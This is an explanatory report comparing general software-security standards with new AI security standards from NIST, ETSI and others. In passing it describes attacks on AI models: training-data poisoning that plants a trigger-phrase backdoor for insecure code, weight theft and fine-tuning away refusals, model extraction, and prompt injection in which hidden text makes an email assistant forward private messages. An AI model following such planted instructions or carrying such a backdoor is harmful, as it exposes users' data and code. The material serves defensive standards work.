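# Secure-development and frontier-AI standards: what they require and how they differ from general software-security standards

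## What security standards are and what general software standards ask for

A security standard is a published document that sets out what an organisation should do to protect its computer systems, its data or the products it sells. Companies follow standards to make their security more systematic, customers use them to compare suppliers, and governments write them into contracts and laws. Most widely used standards deal with ordinary software, which people write line by line, and with the networks and offices where they write it.

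Governments, standards bodies, companies and research institutes have also recently begun writing standards for how developers should build and protect AI models. Much of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time, though each law or standard defines the term differently. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy of them can run or alter the model. The people writing the new standards disagree about how much of the older standards applies to AI models.

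### Who writes standards

In the United States, the main author of security standards is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. Federal law makes NIST responsible for developing minimum security requirements for most government computer systems. Many private companies voluntarily use the same documents, partly because NIST publishes them for free and invites public comment on drafts.

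The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies, which send experts to technical committees and then vote on the text. A joint subcommittee handles information security, and its standards are labelled ISO/IEC. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and readers normally have to buy them. The European Union recognises ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, as one of three bodies that write European standards, so its documents can acquire a role in EU law.

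Industry groups write standards too. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) owns the criteria for SOC 2, an audit report that business customers often ask for from software suppliers. SAFECode, an association of software companies, publishes advice on secure development, some of it jointly with the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS).

### Requirements, products and proof

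Some standards set requirements, which an organisation can meet or fail. Others only give guidance, and nobody can certify a company against guidance alone. ISO and IEC mark requirements with the word "shall" and guidance with "should" or "can". ISO/IEC 27001, for example, sets requirements for managing information security, while its companion ISO/IEC 27002 gives guidance on individual safeguards.

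A customer with enough buying power can make guidance mandatory. Mondaq's *Contractors Should Prepare As NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* describes a set of NIST controls (specific safeguards, such as encrypting stored data) that contractors must follow only once an agency puts them into a contract. The US Department of War has done this with some of them.

Standards also differ in what they cover. Some cover a product, such as when a laboratory tests a cryptographic module against a specification. Others cover how an organisation assigns responsibility, assesses risk and corrects faults. A well-run company can still ship a flawed product, so a certificate for the organisation is weak evidence about any one product it sells. Standards for secure development fall between the two because they cover how an organisation makes a product.

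Under self-declaration, a company states that it meets a standard and takes responsibility for that statement. Under certification, another body examines the company and makes the statement. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, approves the certifiers.

The American government has used both methods. For the most sensitive level of its contractor programme, the Department of War requires a company to hold the level below, implement 24 of NIST's enhanced controls and pass an assessment by a government centre. The controls come from the February 2021 edition, which NIST replaced in May 2026. Mondaq reports that the department plans further rulemaking before it adopts the new edition.

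For commercial software, the government relied on self-declaration. Agencies had to obtain a signed form from the producer before using certain third-party software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). In January 2026, Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, withdrew the requirement as "unproven and burdensome" in his memorandum *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). Each agency now decides what assurance it needs and may still use the form.

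Steve Lipner, who directs SAFECode, disagreed about the form's burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. He complained that the form covered only a subset of the practices NIST recommends, and reasoned that any organisation with a mature security programme would meet that subset almost automatically. That may well be true of SAFECode's members, but it leaves open how hard the form was for a small producer without such a programme.

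### Four general standards

The practices behind that form come from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). Souppaya, Scarfone and Dodson (2022), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.1*, replaced an earlier white paper of 2020 and gave the framework its present form, with four groups of practices:

- Prepare the Organization covers people, processes and tools. A company documents its security requirements, assigns roles, trains its staff and keeps its development, build and test environments apart, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the next.
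- Protect the Software covers access to the code and the integrity of each release. Customers should be able to check that what they received is what the producer shipped.
- Produce Well-Secured Software covers the engineering itself: modelling likely attacks at the design stage, vetting third-party components, and reviewing and testing code.
- Respond to Vulnerabilities covers the period after release, when the producer looks for remaining flaws, fixes them and traces their root causes so that similar ones do not recur.

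Each practice consists of tasks, each with examples and references to other standards. Under Protect the Software, one task is to store all code on the principle of least privilege, giving each person or program only the access its job requires. The examples include restricting access to the code repository, having a designated owner approve every change, and detecting altered files with cryptographic hashes, which are short values computed from a file's contents.

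All of this is guidance. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft of the next edition, describes its practices as a starting point for risk-based planning, not a checklist. It specifies outcomes and leaves each organisation to choose its methods and define terms such as "qualified person" and "well-secured".

This is why the same framework can serve a two-person firm and a multinational, and why two companies can follow it in good faith and end up with very different protection. Assessors need something more concrete, and CIS and SAFECode (2026) have tried to provide it with a guide that links SSDF practices to records that development teams produce and assessors can inspect.

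The revision is unfinished. A 2025 executive order required NIST to update the framework, and NIST released a draft that December with two new practices. The first is to plan for continuous improvement of the development process. The second is to make updates reliable by testing them, releasing them in stages, and letting customers return to the previous version if an update fails. Comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to publish the final text by 31 March. It appears to have missed that date, because in late August its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as final. Neither new practice is specific to AI models, for which NIST already had a separate supplement, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024).

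NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of hundreds of controls in twenty families, from access control to physical protection. No organisation implements all of them. Users pick a starting set based on how much harm a breach would cause, then add, drop or adjust controls to fit the system. NIST describes the catalogue as covering both functionality, the strength of a safeguard, and assurance, the confidence that the safeguard works. The SSDF draft by Booth and colleagues refers readers to the catalogue for detail. Beside the task of storing code with least privilege, for example, it lists the controls on least privilege and on protecting stored information, among others. NIST also updates the catalogue between full revisions, as it did in 2025 with a release on software patches. Biometric Update's *NIST revision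 of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch update security* quoted NIST's Victoria Pillitteri on the aim of issuing standards "at the pace of technology".

Because SP 800-53 is so broad, specialists adapt it with profiles or overlays, which are documents that fit an existing standard to one use by selecting, changing or adding controls. Similarly, NIST's enhanced controls for contractors supplement the general catalogue for systems that a foreign state might target. The May 2026 edition added 80 enhanced controls.

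ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard. It governs how an organisation sets policy, assesses risk and corrects faults. The organisation first decides which parts of its business the system will cover and assesses the risks to information there. It chooses controls to treat those risks, compares them with a reference list in an annex, and justifies whatever it leaves out. It must then measure the results, audit itself, report to senior management and fix what went wrong. An outside certifier checks all this and normally returns every year. ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Guidance on using ISO and IEC standards in a cybersecurity framework* (2026) calls this "a well proven way" to put risk-based security into practice, though ISO/IEC also publishes the standard it is praising. A certificate is evidence that a company has a working process for deciding how much security it needs, but much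 weaker evidence that it decided correctly. The certificate may also cover only one office or product line, which a reader who skips the statement of scope may not notice. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same method to managing AI.

SOC 2 is an audit report rather than a certification, although companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified". The company describes its system and controls, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on them against the AICPA's criteria. Security is always in scope; availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, often six to twelve months, which makes it more informative. Both types go out of date, and Mondaq's *Rethinking Risk Assessments For Tech Transactions And Mergers And Acquisitions*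 points out that buyers routinely accept SOC 2 reports and similar documents that may be months or years old by the time a deal closes.

### How developers make a model, and where attackers get in

All four standards were written with conventional software and IT systems in mind. An AI model is built differently, and some attacks on it have no close equivalent in a conventional program.

A developer first collects, buys or generates a very large body of text, computer code and often images, then filters it. Training starts from random weights. The training software gives the model a passage, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, then repeats this an enormous number of times. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Hardware fails during that time, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of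 the weights from which a failed run can resume.

The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, ratings or tasks. This turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines certain requests. At deployment, the developer either keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send queries, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Many products now also connect the model to tools so that it can search the web, read email or run code.

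In data poisoning, an attack on the early stages, the attacker plants or alters training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend, such as writing insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Developers gather much of their data from the open web, where anyone can publish. The behavior the model learns is hard to find afterwards. The SSDF's practice on code review applies to human-readable code, and a reviewer cannot read a file of weights that way.

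Weight theft means copying the weights themselves. They can be stolen from the first useful checkpoint until the developer deletes the last copy, whether they are in training clusters, in backups or on the servers that answer customers. A thief with suitable hardware can run the model without paying for its training, and can often remove the refusals that the developer put in with a modest amount of further fine-tuning.

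Model extraction gives an attacker a similar result without a break-in. The attacker sends the deployed model many queries and trains another model on the answers. The imitation is usually weaker than the original, but making it requires only user access, whether through one account or several thousand. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't prevent this, so the developer has to detect the attack from the pattern of queries.

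Prompt injection also happens at deployment. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an incoming email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. For example, an assistant with access to someone's inbox might forward private messages after reading instructions hidden in white text on a white background. Database software once had a similar weakness, which programmers largely fixed by separating commands from data. A language model receives both as one stream of text, and nobody has yet found an equally reliable way to separate them.

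### Three meanings of "secure"

People who call an AI model secure may mean different things. The traditional aim is to protect the model from attackers, so that nobody steals the weights, tampers with the training data or takes the service offline. This aim fits ISO/IEC's definition of information security as the preservation of "confidentiality, integrity and availability". Stealing the weights breaches their confidentiality, and tampering with the training data breaches its integrity.

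Another aim is to protect users from a compromised model. A poisoned coding assistant harms the company that installs the code it writes, and a prompt injection against an email assistant harms the owner of the inbox. General software standards share this aim in part, since much of the SSDF is meant to keep vulnerabilities out of the software customers receive. Protecting users doesn't always require keeping the weights secret. A developer that publishes its weights may still sign the files so that users can tell the genuine model from an altered copy.

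The remaining aim is to protect the world from what the model can do. Suppose a model can give a competent chemist real help in making a weapon. If its weights are secure, its training data is clean, and it answers promptly when the chemist asks, then confidentiality, integrity and availability are all intact, and the developer could hold every certificate described above. An assessor who looks only for intrusions and vulnerabilities will miss the danger, because the model is working as built. Such a capability also makes the traditional aim more important, because a thief who copies the model gets the capability without the developer's refusals or monitoring.

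Much of the disagreement over AI standards comes from people giving these aims different weight. There are five main approaches:

1. Extend existing software-security standards by adding practices and controls for AI, so that developers can build on frameworks they already use.
2. Write a separate security baseline for AI systems, organised around how developers make and run models and around the attacks peculiar to them.
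3. Certify the developer's management system, on the reasoning that a sound process for finding and treating risks will keep up with a changing technology better than a fixed list of safeguards.
4. Set protection by the strength of the expected attacker, as the American research institute RAND does in its scale of five security levels for model weights, from SL1 to SL5.
5. Regulate what the model itself can do, by testing it for dangerous abilities and demanding stronger safeguards once it crosses a capability threshold.

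## The case for extending existing software-security standards

The case for extending existing standards starts from the fact that an AI model is software. Its weights are stored on servers, and engineers reach them through accounts, networks and cloud services, as they do the company's other files. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, a page about adapting the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI, argues that the security of an AI system is "closely intertwined" with that of the IT infrastructure it runs on. A thief can copy the weights with an engineer's stolen password or through an unpatched server, and general standards already address both risks.

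Supporters add that most breaches exploit ordinary weaknesses like these, so a developer should fix them before worrying about exotic attacks. This claim generalises from conventional IT. It probably holds for criminals, who take the easiest way in, but less well for a foreign intelligence service with the time and money to look for a harder one.

NIST points out that many organisations already use SP 800-53 controls and have people and procedures for planning and assessing them. A separate AI standard would give those people a second set of documents to maintain, much of it about the same passwords and servers. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) quotes a similar point from Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Jernite welcomed NIST's AI guidance because "we're taking things that are proven and adapting them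 to a new context".

Finally, a profile or overlay shows exactly what is new. If the parent standard already has a control on least privilege, the overlay's author only has to write down what changes when the control protects a file of weights, and a security team can go straight to those changes. Where the author adds nothing, they are in effect claiming that the old control is enough, and readers who disagree can dispute that specific claim. A standalone AI standard mixes old advice with new, so each reader has to separate them.

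NIST has three projects that extend its existing security guidance to AI. SP 800-218A, the only one finished, adapts the SSDF for people who build models. A set of control overlays will adapt SP 800-53, and the Cyber AI Profile will adapt the Cybersecurity Framework.

### What SP 800-218A adds to the SSDF

Booth and colleagues wrote SP 800-218A (July 2024) for three audiences. AI model producers develop their own generative models or "dual-use foundation models", which are large general models that could pose a serious security risk. AI system producers build software on top of such a model. AI system acquirers buy that software. One model may pass through all three, so the acquirer can sign an agreement setting out who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest that it has done its part.

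The profile covers model development, from finding data through designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating the model to building it into other software. It assumes the reader also has the SSDF, so it cannot be used on its own.

Most of the document is a table. Each row gives an SSDF task, its priority for AI development (high, medium or low) and AI-specific comments. Each comment is labelled R for a recommendation (something the organisation should do), C for a consideration (something it should consider doing) or N for a note that only gives information. The labels are added to the SSDF's numbering, so PS.1.3.R4 is the fourth recommendation on the third task of the first practice under Protect the Software. The last column lists related material, such as NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A tag marks each place where the profile departs from the SSDF's wording.

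This layout lets readers count what is new. The profile keeps all 42 SSDF tasks, rewording three of them, and adds six, for a total of 48. Ten of the 48 are marked only "No additions to SSDF 1.1". The other 38 have AI-specific comments, but some of these add little. For example, the only addition to the task on getting management's support is that leadership should commit to secure development practices involving AI models, which a sceptic could fairly say a competent team would have worked out.

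The six new tasks have more substance, and four of them are high priority. Three make up a new practice, PW.3, on confirming the integrity of training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data before use:

- PW.3.1 (high) is to analyse the data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering, and to reduce whatever risks turn up. The suggested methods include anomaly detection, filtering and fact-checking, and the developer should consider having a person examine the data as well.
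- PW.3.2 (medium) is to track where all the data came from, when that is known, and to document which data have no known origin. Booth and colleagues accept that some never will.
- PW.3.3 (medium) is to include adversarial samples, inputs designed to fool the model, in training and testing so that the model learns to withstand them.

Two more tasks extend the SSDF's Protect the Software group beyond code. PS.1.2 is to protect all training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning data from unauthorised access and modification, and PS.1.3 is to do the same for model weights and configuration parameters. The developer should keep the weights apart from the data, monitor them continuously, and limit access to people and programs that need it. For models whose weights are public, the monitoring covers only integrity because the weights are not confidential. The sixth new task, PO.5.3, is to monitor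 development environments continuously for suspicious activity, with automatic alerts when something involving a model passes a risk threshold.

Some of the most demanding advice is added to an existing task, PS.1.1, on storing code with least privilege. The task now also covers weights and reward models, which grade another model's answers during training. Developers should store reward models separately from the models they grade and permit only indirect access to weights. They should also consider preventing all human access to weights, which would be a large change for a laboratory whose researchers routinely load checkpoints to diagnose problems.

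### What the profile leaves out

The profile excludes deployment, operation and most data governance. It includes advice on validating prompts and logging a model's inputs and outputs, but little on how a company running a chatbot could detect someone copying the model through thousands of accounts. It addresses only cybersecurity risk, and Booth and colleagues refer readers elsewhere for privacy, intellectual property and bias. The profile has no test for dangerous abilities and no rule that a more dangerous model needs stronger protection.

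It also doesn't specify how much security is enough. PS.1.3.R4 calls for additional "risk-proportionate" measures to protect weights, with examples ranging from encryption to air-gapped environments, which have no connection to outside networks. Encrypting a disk takes an afternoon, while moving the development of a frontier model onto an isolated network could change how the whole company works. Each developer decides which of these measures its risk justifies.

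The profile, by Booth and colleagues, exists because Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed NIST to write a companion to the SSDF for AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but this had limited effect on the profile. NIST had issued it under a standing law, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, and companies had only ever followed it voluntarily. NIST still lists it as final. But the profile takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the order, so readers must consult the revoked order to see exactly which models NIST had in mind. NIST is also no longer under that order's instruction to work on the subject, though it has chosen to base its control overlays partly on the profile.

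### One altered dataset, with and without the profile

Suppose a developer of a coding assistant licenses 200,000 programming questions and answers from a supplier and fine-tunes its model on them. Before delivery, an intruder at the supplier changes 300 of the answers so that the model learns to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. Four months after the assistant's release, the supplier discovers the intrusion and tells its customers. The table lists the main tasks that apply at each stage.

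| Stage | Under the plain SSDF | What the AI profile adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a supplier | Tell suppliers of commercial software components what security the developer requires (PO.1.3) | Include the security of AI model development in those requirements (PO.1.3.R1) |
| Receiving the data | Verify that third-party software components meet the requirements (PW.4.4) | Verify the integrity, provenance and security of acquired datasets before use (PW.4.4.R1) |
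| Preparing the data | No equivalent task | Analyse the data for poisoning and tampering (PW.3.1); track its origin and record gaps (PW.3.2) |
| Storing the data | Store code with least privilege (PS.1.1) | Protect training data from unauthorised changes (PS.1.2); consider keeping a copy for later reference (PS.1.2.C1) |
| Testing and release | Review and test the code (PW.7.2, PW.8.2); keep provenance data for each component (PS.3.2) | Scan the model for backdoors (PW.7.2.R1); retest after adding a data source (PW.8.2.R2); track the model's derivatives (PS.3.2.R1) |
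| Hearing of the alteration | Investigate credible reports (RV.1.1); plan and carry out a response (RV.2.2) | Take account of the time and cost of rebuilding (RV.2.2.R1); have criteria for withdrawing a model or rolling it back (RV.2.2.R2) |
| Finding the cause | Determine the root cause (RV.3.1); look for similar flaws (RV.3.3) | A note that reviewing old training data can help to identify some causes (RV.3.1.N1) |

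The plain SSDF is weakest at the start, because a team could reasonably decide that a file of questions and answers isn't a "software component". PW.4.4 then wouldn't apply, and no other task would require anyone to open the file. The profile names datasets, which removes the ambiguity about whether the file is covered.

Opening the file may not have helped. An integrity check confirms that the developer received what the supplier sent, and here the supplier sent the altered version. The provenance record would correctly name a reputable company. The analysis under PW.3.1 would have to find 300 bad answers among 200,000, which is hard because plenty of honest programmers also write insecure code. The later scan for backdoors would be similarly hard because the testers don't know the phrase. A developer could carry out every one of these tasks properly and still release the poisoned model.

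The profile makes more difference after the supplier's call. If the developer has kept the records described in PW.3.2 and PS.3.2, it can find out that day which models it trained on the dataset and which it later derived from them. Under the plain SSDF, it might have the same records, but only if somebody had thought of the dataset as a component. Without them, it may have to treat every model from those months as suspect.

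The developer then has to repair the model. In ordinary software, it would replace the faulty component and ship an update, but it can't reliably remove from the model's weights what the model learned from 300 answers. The dependable repair is to return to a checkpoint from before the fine-tuning, clean the data, retrain and retest. Customers need something to use in the meantime, so it helps to decide beforehand when to withdraw a model and which earlier version to restore. The SSDF's general instruction to plan a response would allow for all this, but the profile makes the developer think about it before the emergency.

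The profile is weaker on finding the cause. To learn which answers the intruder changed, the developer needs the data as it was when training began. But the profile lists keeping a copy only as a consideration, to follow "if feasible", and gives low priority to the broader task of archiving each release (PS.3.1). A developer could skip both in good faith. It would then depend on its supplier's account of what happened, and if the supplier's records are also poor, the cause may never be found.

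### Control overlays for SP 800-53

SP 800-218A describes what a developer should achieve but mostly leaves open how to achieve it. NIST's Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) are supposed to be more concrete. NIST published a concept paper for them in August 2025, and the announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, lists five uses the overlays will cover: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

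According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the agency renamed the project COSIS on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told federal bodies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays still cover everyday tools such as chatbots, and NIST did not change its earlier documents.

The latest text is an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) issued for a workshop in January. It covers organisations that use and fine-tune models to make forecasts, and it works through two cases, predicting when machinery will fail and screening job applicants. NIST first matches each attack in its taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls that would counter it, then sets aside the controls that an organisation should already have, and finally tailors the rest to the use.

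For the second step, NIST assumes that the organisation has already implemented the catalogue's moderate baseline, the starting set of controls for systems where a breach would do serious but not catastrophic harm. Five of the outline's eleven sample controls belong to that baseline, and six go beyond it.

Least privilege is one of the five. The overlay adds that the rule covers machine identities as well as people, so the organisation should consider giving each training pipeline and monitoring agent its own account, with access only to specific datasets and models. Preventing exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, is one of the six. NIST adds that an attacker may extract information from a deployed model just by using it, and suggests tests for this.

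All eleven samples add explanatory discussion, and the one on vulnerability scanning also specifies how often to scan. None changes the wording of the control itself, which supporters of extension can take as evidence that the existing controls were already general enough. But NIST chose the samples to show the level of detail it had in mind, the full list is much longer, and NIST has asked whether to add controls that SP 800-53 lacks. Predictive AI is also the easiest case for extension, because a model that forecasts equipment failures is much closer to conventional software than a frontier model is.

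The overlay for AI developers would be a better test. NIST intends it to map SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A and in NIST's draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. A developer could then look up which controls to use for a broad task such as protecting its weights. The January outline puts this overlay fourth in a series of five. NIST first hoped to publish a draft of one overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and later moved the target to between April and June. Its project page of 20 October 2026 still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST planned to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources, which now looks optimistic.

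### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's third project covers the whole organisation. The Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general guide to running a security programme, lists 106 outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI changes each outcome in three areas: protecting an organisation's AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cyber defence ("Defend") and withstanding attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). It gives every outcome a proposed priority in each area, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational), and describes these ratings as subjective.

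Outcomes judged to raise nothing specific to AI are marked "standard cybersecurity practices apply". This phrase is common, and under Secure it is the entry for seven of the ten outcomes on supply-chain risk. Several of these still have a high or moderate priority because AI systems depend on more suppliers than most software does, but the methods for dealing with suppliers stay the same. This supports the case for extension fairly well, since the team that already manages suppliers can continue as before and mainly needs to know that the job now matters more.

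The other three outcomes do change, mostly because of data. Megas and colleagues treat all data going into a model as part of its supply chain, and want organisations to give the origin of data as much weight as the origin of software and hardware. For another outcome, on data inventories, they add that an organisation should record changes made to a dataset in memory during training, because an unexplained change may be a sign of poisoning. Such records would have helped the developer in the dataset example find out what its model had learned from.

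Some additions have no obvious counterpart in older guidance. One is to sort network traffic into four groups, one of them for traffic that AI tools generate inside the organisation. Another is to follow academic AI research for warnings, since new ways of manipulating models often appear there before they reach the usual security bulletins.

The draft's breadth limits its usefulness to frontier developers. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave "AI" undefined, and their examples range from large language models to search engines and scheduling software. A restaurant that uses AI to forecast demand and a company training the world's most capable model would get the same entries and suggested priorities, though each may adjust the priorities. Megas and colleagues also assume that the organisation already has a security programme.

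This document is also unfinished. Comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three working sessions in April and May. NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". An initial public draft comes next, so final guidance is not imminent.

### Inherited assumptions and optional guidance

The main objection to all three projects is that a profile keeps the assumptions of the standard it extends. The SSDF assumes that a producer can find a flaw, fix it and trace it to a cause. With a trained model, each of those steps may fail, as the dataset example showed. Booth and colleagues concede much of this, writing that AI blurs the boundary between code and data, that some models are too complex to inspect thoroughly, and that a developer cannot fully track how training produced the final weights. They advise following secure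 practices where possible and documenting the parts those practices don't cover, but for a frontier model, most of what matters may be impossible to document.

The overlays have a similar problem because they assume a moderate baseline, which is sensible for a company that screens job applicants but not for a developer whose weights a foreign government would like to steal. The January outline also applies its sample control on exfiltration only during deployment and maintenance, on the reasoning that ordinary IT methods may be enough during training. But a frontier developer's training cluster contains many checkpoints worth stealing. NIST wrote the outline for users of predictive AI, so this isn't an error, but it shows how an assumption could carry over unnoticed from one overlay to the next.

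Standards writers can, however, change what they inherit. NIST calls the moderate baseline an assumption that it intends to revisit, and an overlay can start from no baseline at all. A profile can add an entire practice when its parent has nothing suitable, as happened with PW.3. Writers outside NIST can also go further than NIST has, as in the SP 800-53 overlay for SL5, the top of RAND's scale. Extending an existing standard therefore doesn't force anyone to settle for weak protection, but it does make weak protection the default, because whatever the writers forget to question stays unchanged.

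The other half of the objection is that all of this is guidance. NIST says organisations don't have to use the overlays and can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. SP 800-218A is as flexible as the SSDF in this respect, so two developers could both follow it and protect their weights very differently.

Supporters can answer that buyers and governments make guidance binding, as American agencies did when they required signed forms based on the SSDF. A profile suits this use because its tasks are numbered. A customer could write PW.3.2 into a contract and ask to see the provenance records without waiting for a new law or standard. Harder items, such as protecting model weights, are more difficult to write into a contract. If the contract only repeats the call for "risk-proportionate" measures, the developer is left to judge its own risk. The customer would have to name the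 measures itself, and few customers know enough about defending a frontier model to do that.

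## The case for a separate security baseline for AI systems

A separate baseline is a short set of minimum requirements for any AI system that a buyer can put into a contract unchanged. This is practical for customers who don't know how to defend an AI model, because they could rely on a list that specialists have already written. The leading example is the European Standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which is 16 pages long, with only six pages of provisions. NIST's AI profile, by contrast, works only alongside the SSDF.

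Supporters also argue that AI systems face attacks that software standards do not mention. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which ETSI later adopted almost word for word, cites data poisoning, indirect prompt injection and differences in how organisations manage data as reasons for a separate document. A team with only a software standard may not realise that the standard covers training data, which an AI baseline makes clear by mentioning poisoning.

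AI also has more kinds of supplier. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, divides AI supply chains into computing capacity, models and software libraries, and data. Different companies supply each, though some supply more than one. In the earlier example of the altered dataset, the intruder broke into the company that sold the data. NIST's profile has advice for the developer that bought the dataset but none addressed to the seller. Under EN 304 223, the seller would probably count as a "data custodian", with its own duty to protect training data from unauthorised access. This is probably the best argument for a separate baseline, because a profile is written for the same audience as the standard it adapts.

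### From agency guidelines to a European Standard

In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its American counterpart CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which 19 international partners endorsed. The agencies warn of "novel security vulnerabilities" that developers must consider alongside standard cyber threats (Australian Signals Directorate, 2023). The guidelines are advisory and are aimed primarily at companies whose products use a hosted model or an external API, and secondarily at companies training the largest models.

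The British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then turned this advice into requirements. Between May and August 2024, it consulted on a plan to write a voluntary code and take it to ETSI. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses, with 80% in favour of the plan and 83% to 90% in favour of each of the 12 proposed principles. Respondents selected themselves, so these figures are better evidence that the principles were uncontroversial than that they were sufficient.

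The final Code came out in January 2025 with 13 principles. It uses "shall" for requirements, although the Code as a whole is voluntary. DSIT (2025) said it would submit the text to ETSI and later update the Code to match the resulting standard.

ETSI published its version that April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. ETSI (2025) counted "72 trackable principles" in it. To turn it into a European Standard, ETSI had to submit it to the national standards bodies of more than 30 countries. That procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, and the standard, EN 304 223, appeared in December. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

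The text changed little between the April specification and the European Standard, but ETSI changed the status of the documents it cites. The April specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists 21 outside documents as "necessary" for applying it. They include ISO/IEC 27001, a draft of a NIST risk framework that NIST had already finished, and the beta version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. The European Standard lists all 21 as background reading, so a company no longer has to work out how to apply documents such as OpenAI's policy in order to conform.

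ETSI's *A world first* (2026) claims that EN 304 223's new status as a European Standard brings wider adoption and stronger credibility, and that the standard can support the cybersecurity provisions of the EU's AI Act. But EN 304 223 is still voluntary, and a European Standard isn't automatically a harmonised standard, which gives companies that follow it a presumption of complying with a law.

### Scope, roles and principles

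EN 304 223 covers AI models and systems, including generative AI. It has no size or capability threshold, so the same 72 provisions apply to a shop's chatbot and a frontier model. ETSI did not design it for academics who build and test systems only for research and will never deploy them.

ETSI defines five roles, and one organisation can hold several:

- Developers create or adapt a model or system.
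- System operators deploy it in their infrastructure or maintain it.
- Data custodians control permissions for the data and look after its integrity.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system. Their only duty is to help protect sensitive data.
- Affected entities have no duties. ETSI defines them, rather oddly, as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems.

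A frontier developer that trains a model and serves it to customers is both a developer and a system operator, and usually a data custodian.

The 13 principles are organized by the five phases of a system's life cycle. The table shows how many provisions under each principle contain requirements ("shall"), recommendations ("should") or both.

| Phase | Principle | Shall | Should | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
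| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Design | 2. Design for security as well as performance | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 | 0 |
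| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and mitigations | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor the system | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 45 | 23 | 4 |

Of the 72 provisions in EN 304 223, 49 contain at least one requirement, so its wording is much firmer than anything in NIST's three projects. Every provision on the supply chain is a requirement, but most of those on testing and monitoring, where AI poses the hardest problems, are recommendations. One of the four provisions that mix requirements with recommendations is particularly awkward for the case for a separate baseline. Under 5.1.3-1, developers and operators "shall" analyse threats to their systems, but only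 "should" make the analysis cover AI-specific attacks such as poisoning.

### What a general standard would not contain

Much of EN 304 223 would suit any software company, such as the duty to keep an inventory of assets. The following provisions would look out of place in a general standard:

- **5.1.3-1.2 (shall):** Developers manage the risks of "superfluous functionalities". ETSI's example is a model that can process several kinds of input, such as images and text, in a system that needs only one. A programmer can delete unused code, but an unused ability in a trained model is still there for an attacker to try.
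- **5.1.3-2 (shall):** Developers tell operators about threats that "cannot be resolved by Developers", and operators tell end-users. Ordinary vulnerability handling assumes that a fix will come eventually. For prompt injection, it may not.
- **5.2.2-2 (shall):** Developers that offer outside access to a model apply controls against attacks through that access, for example by "placing limits on model access rate". Web services have long limited requests to prevent overload, but here the aim is also to stop someone from copying the model through its answers.
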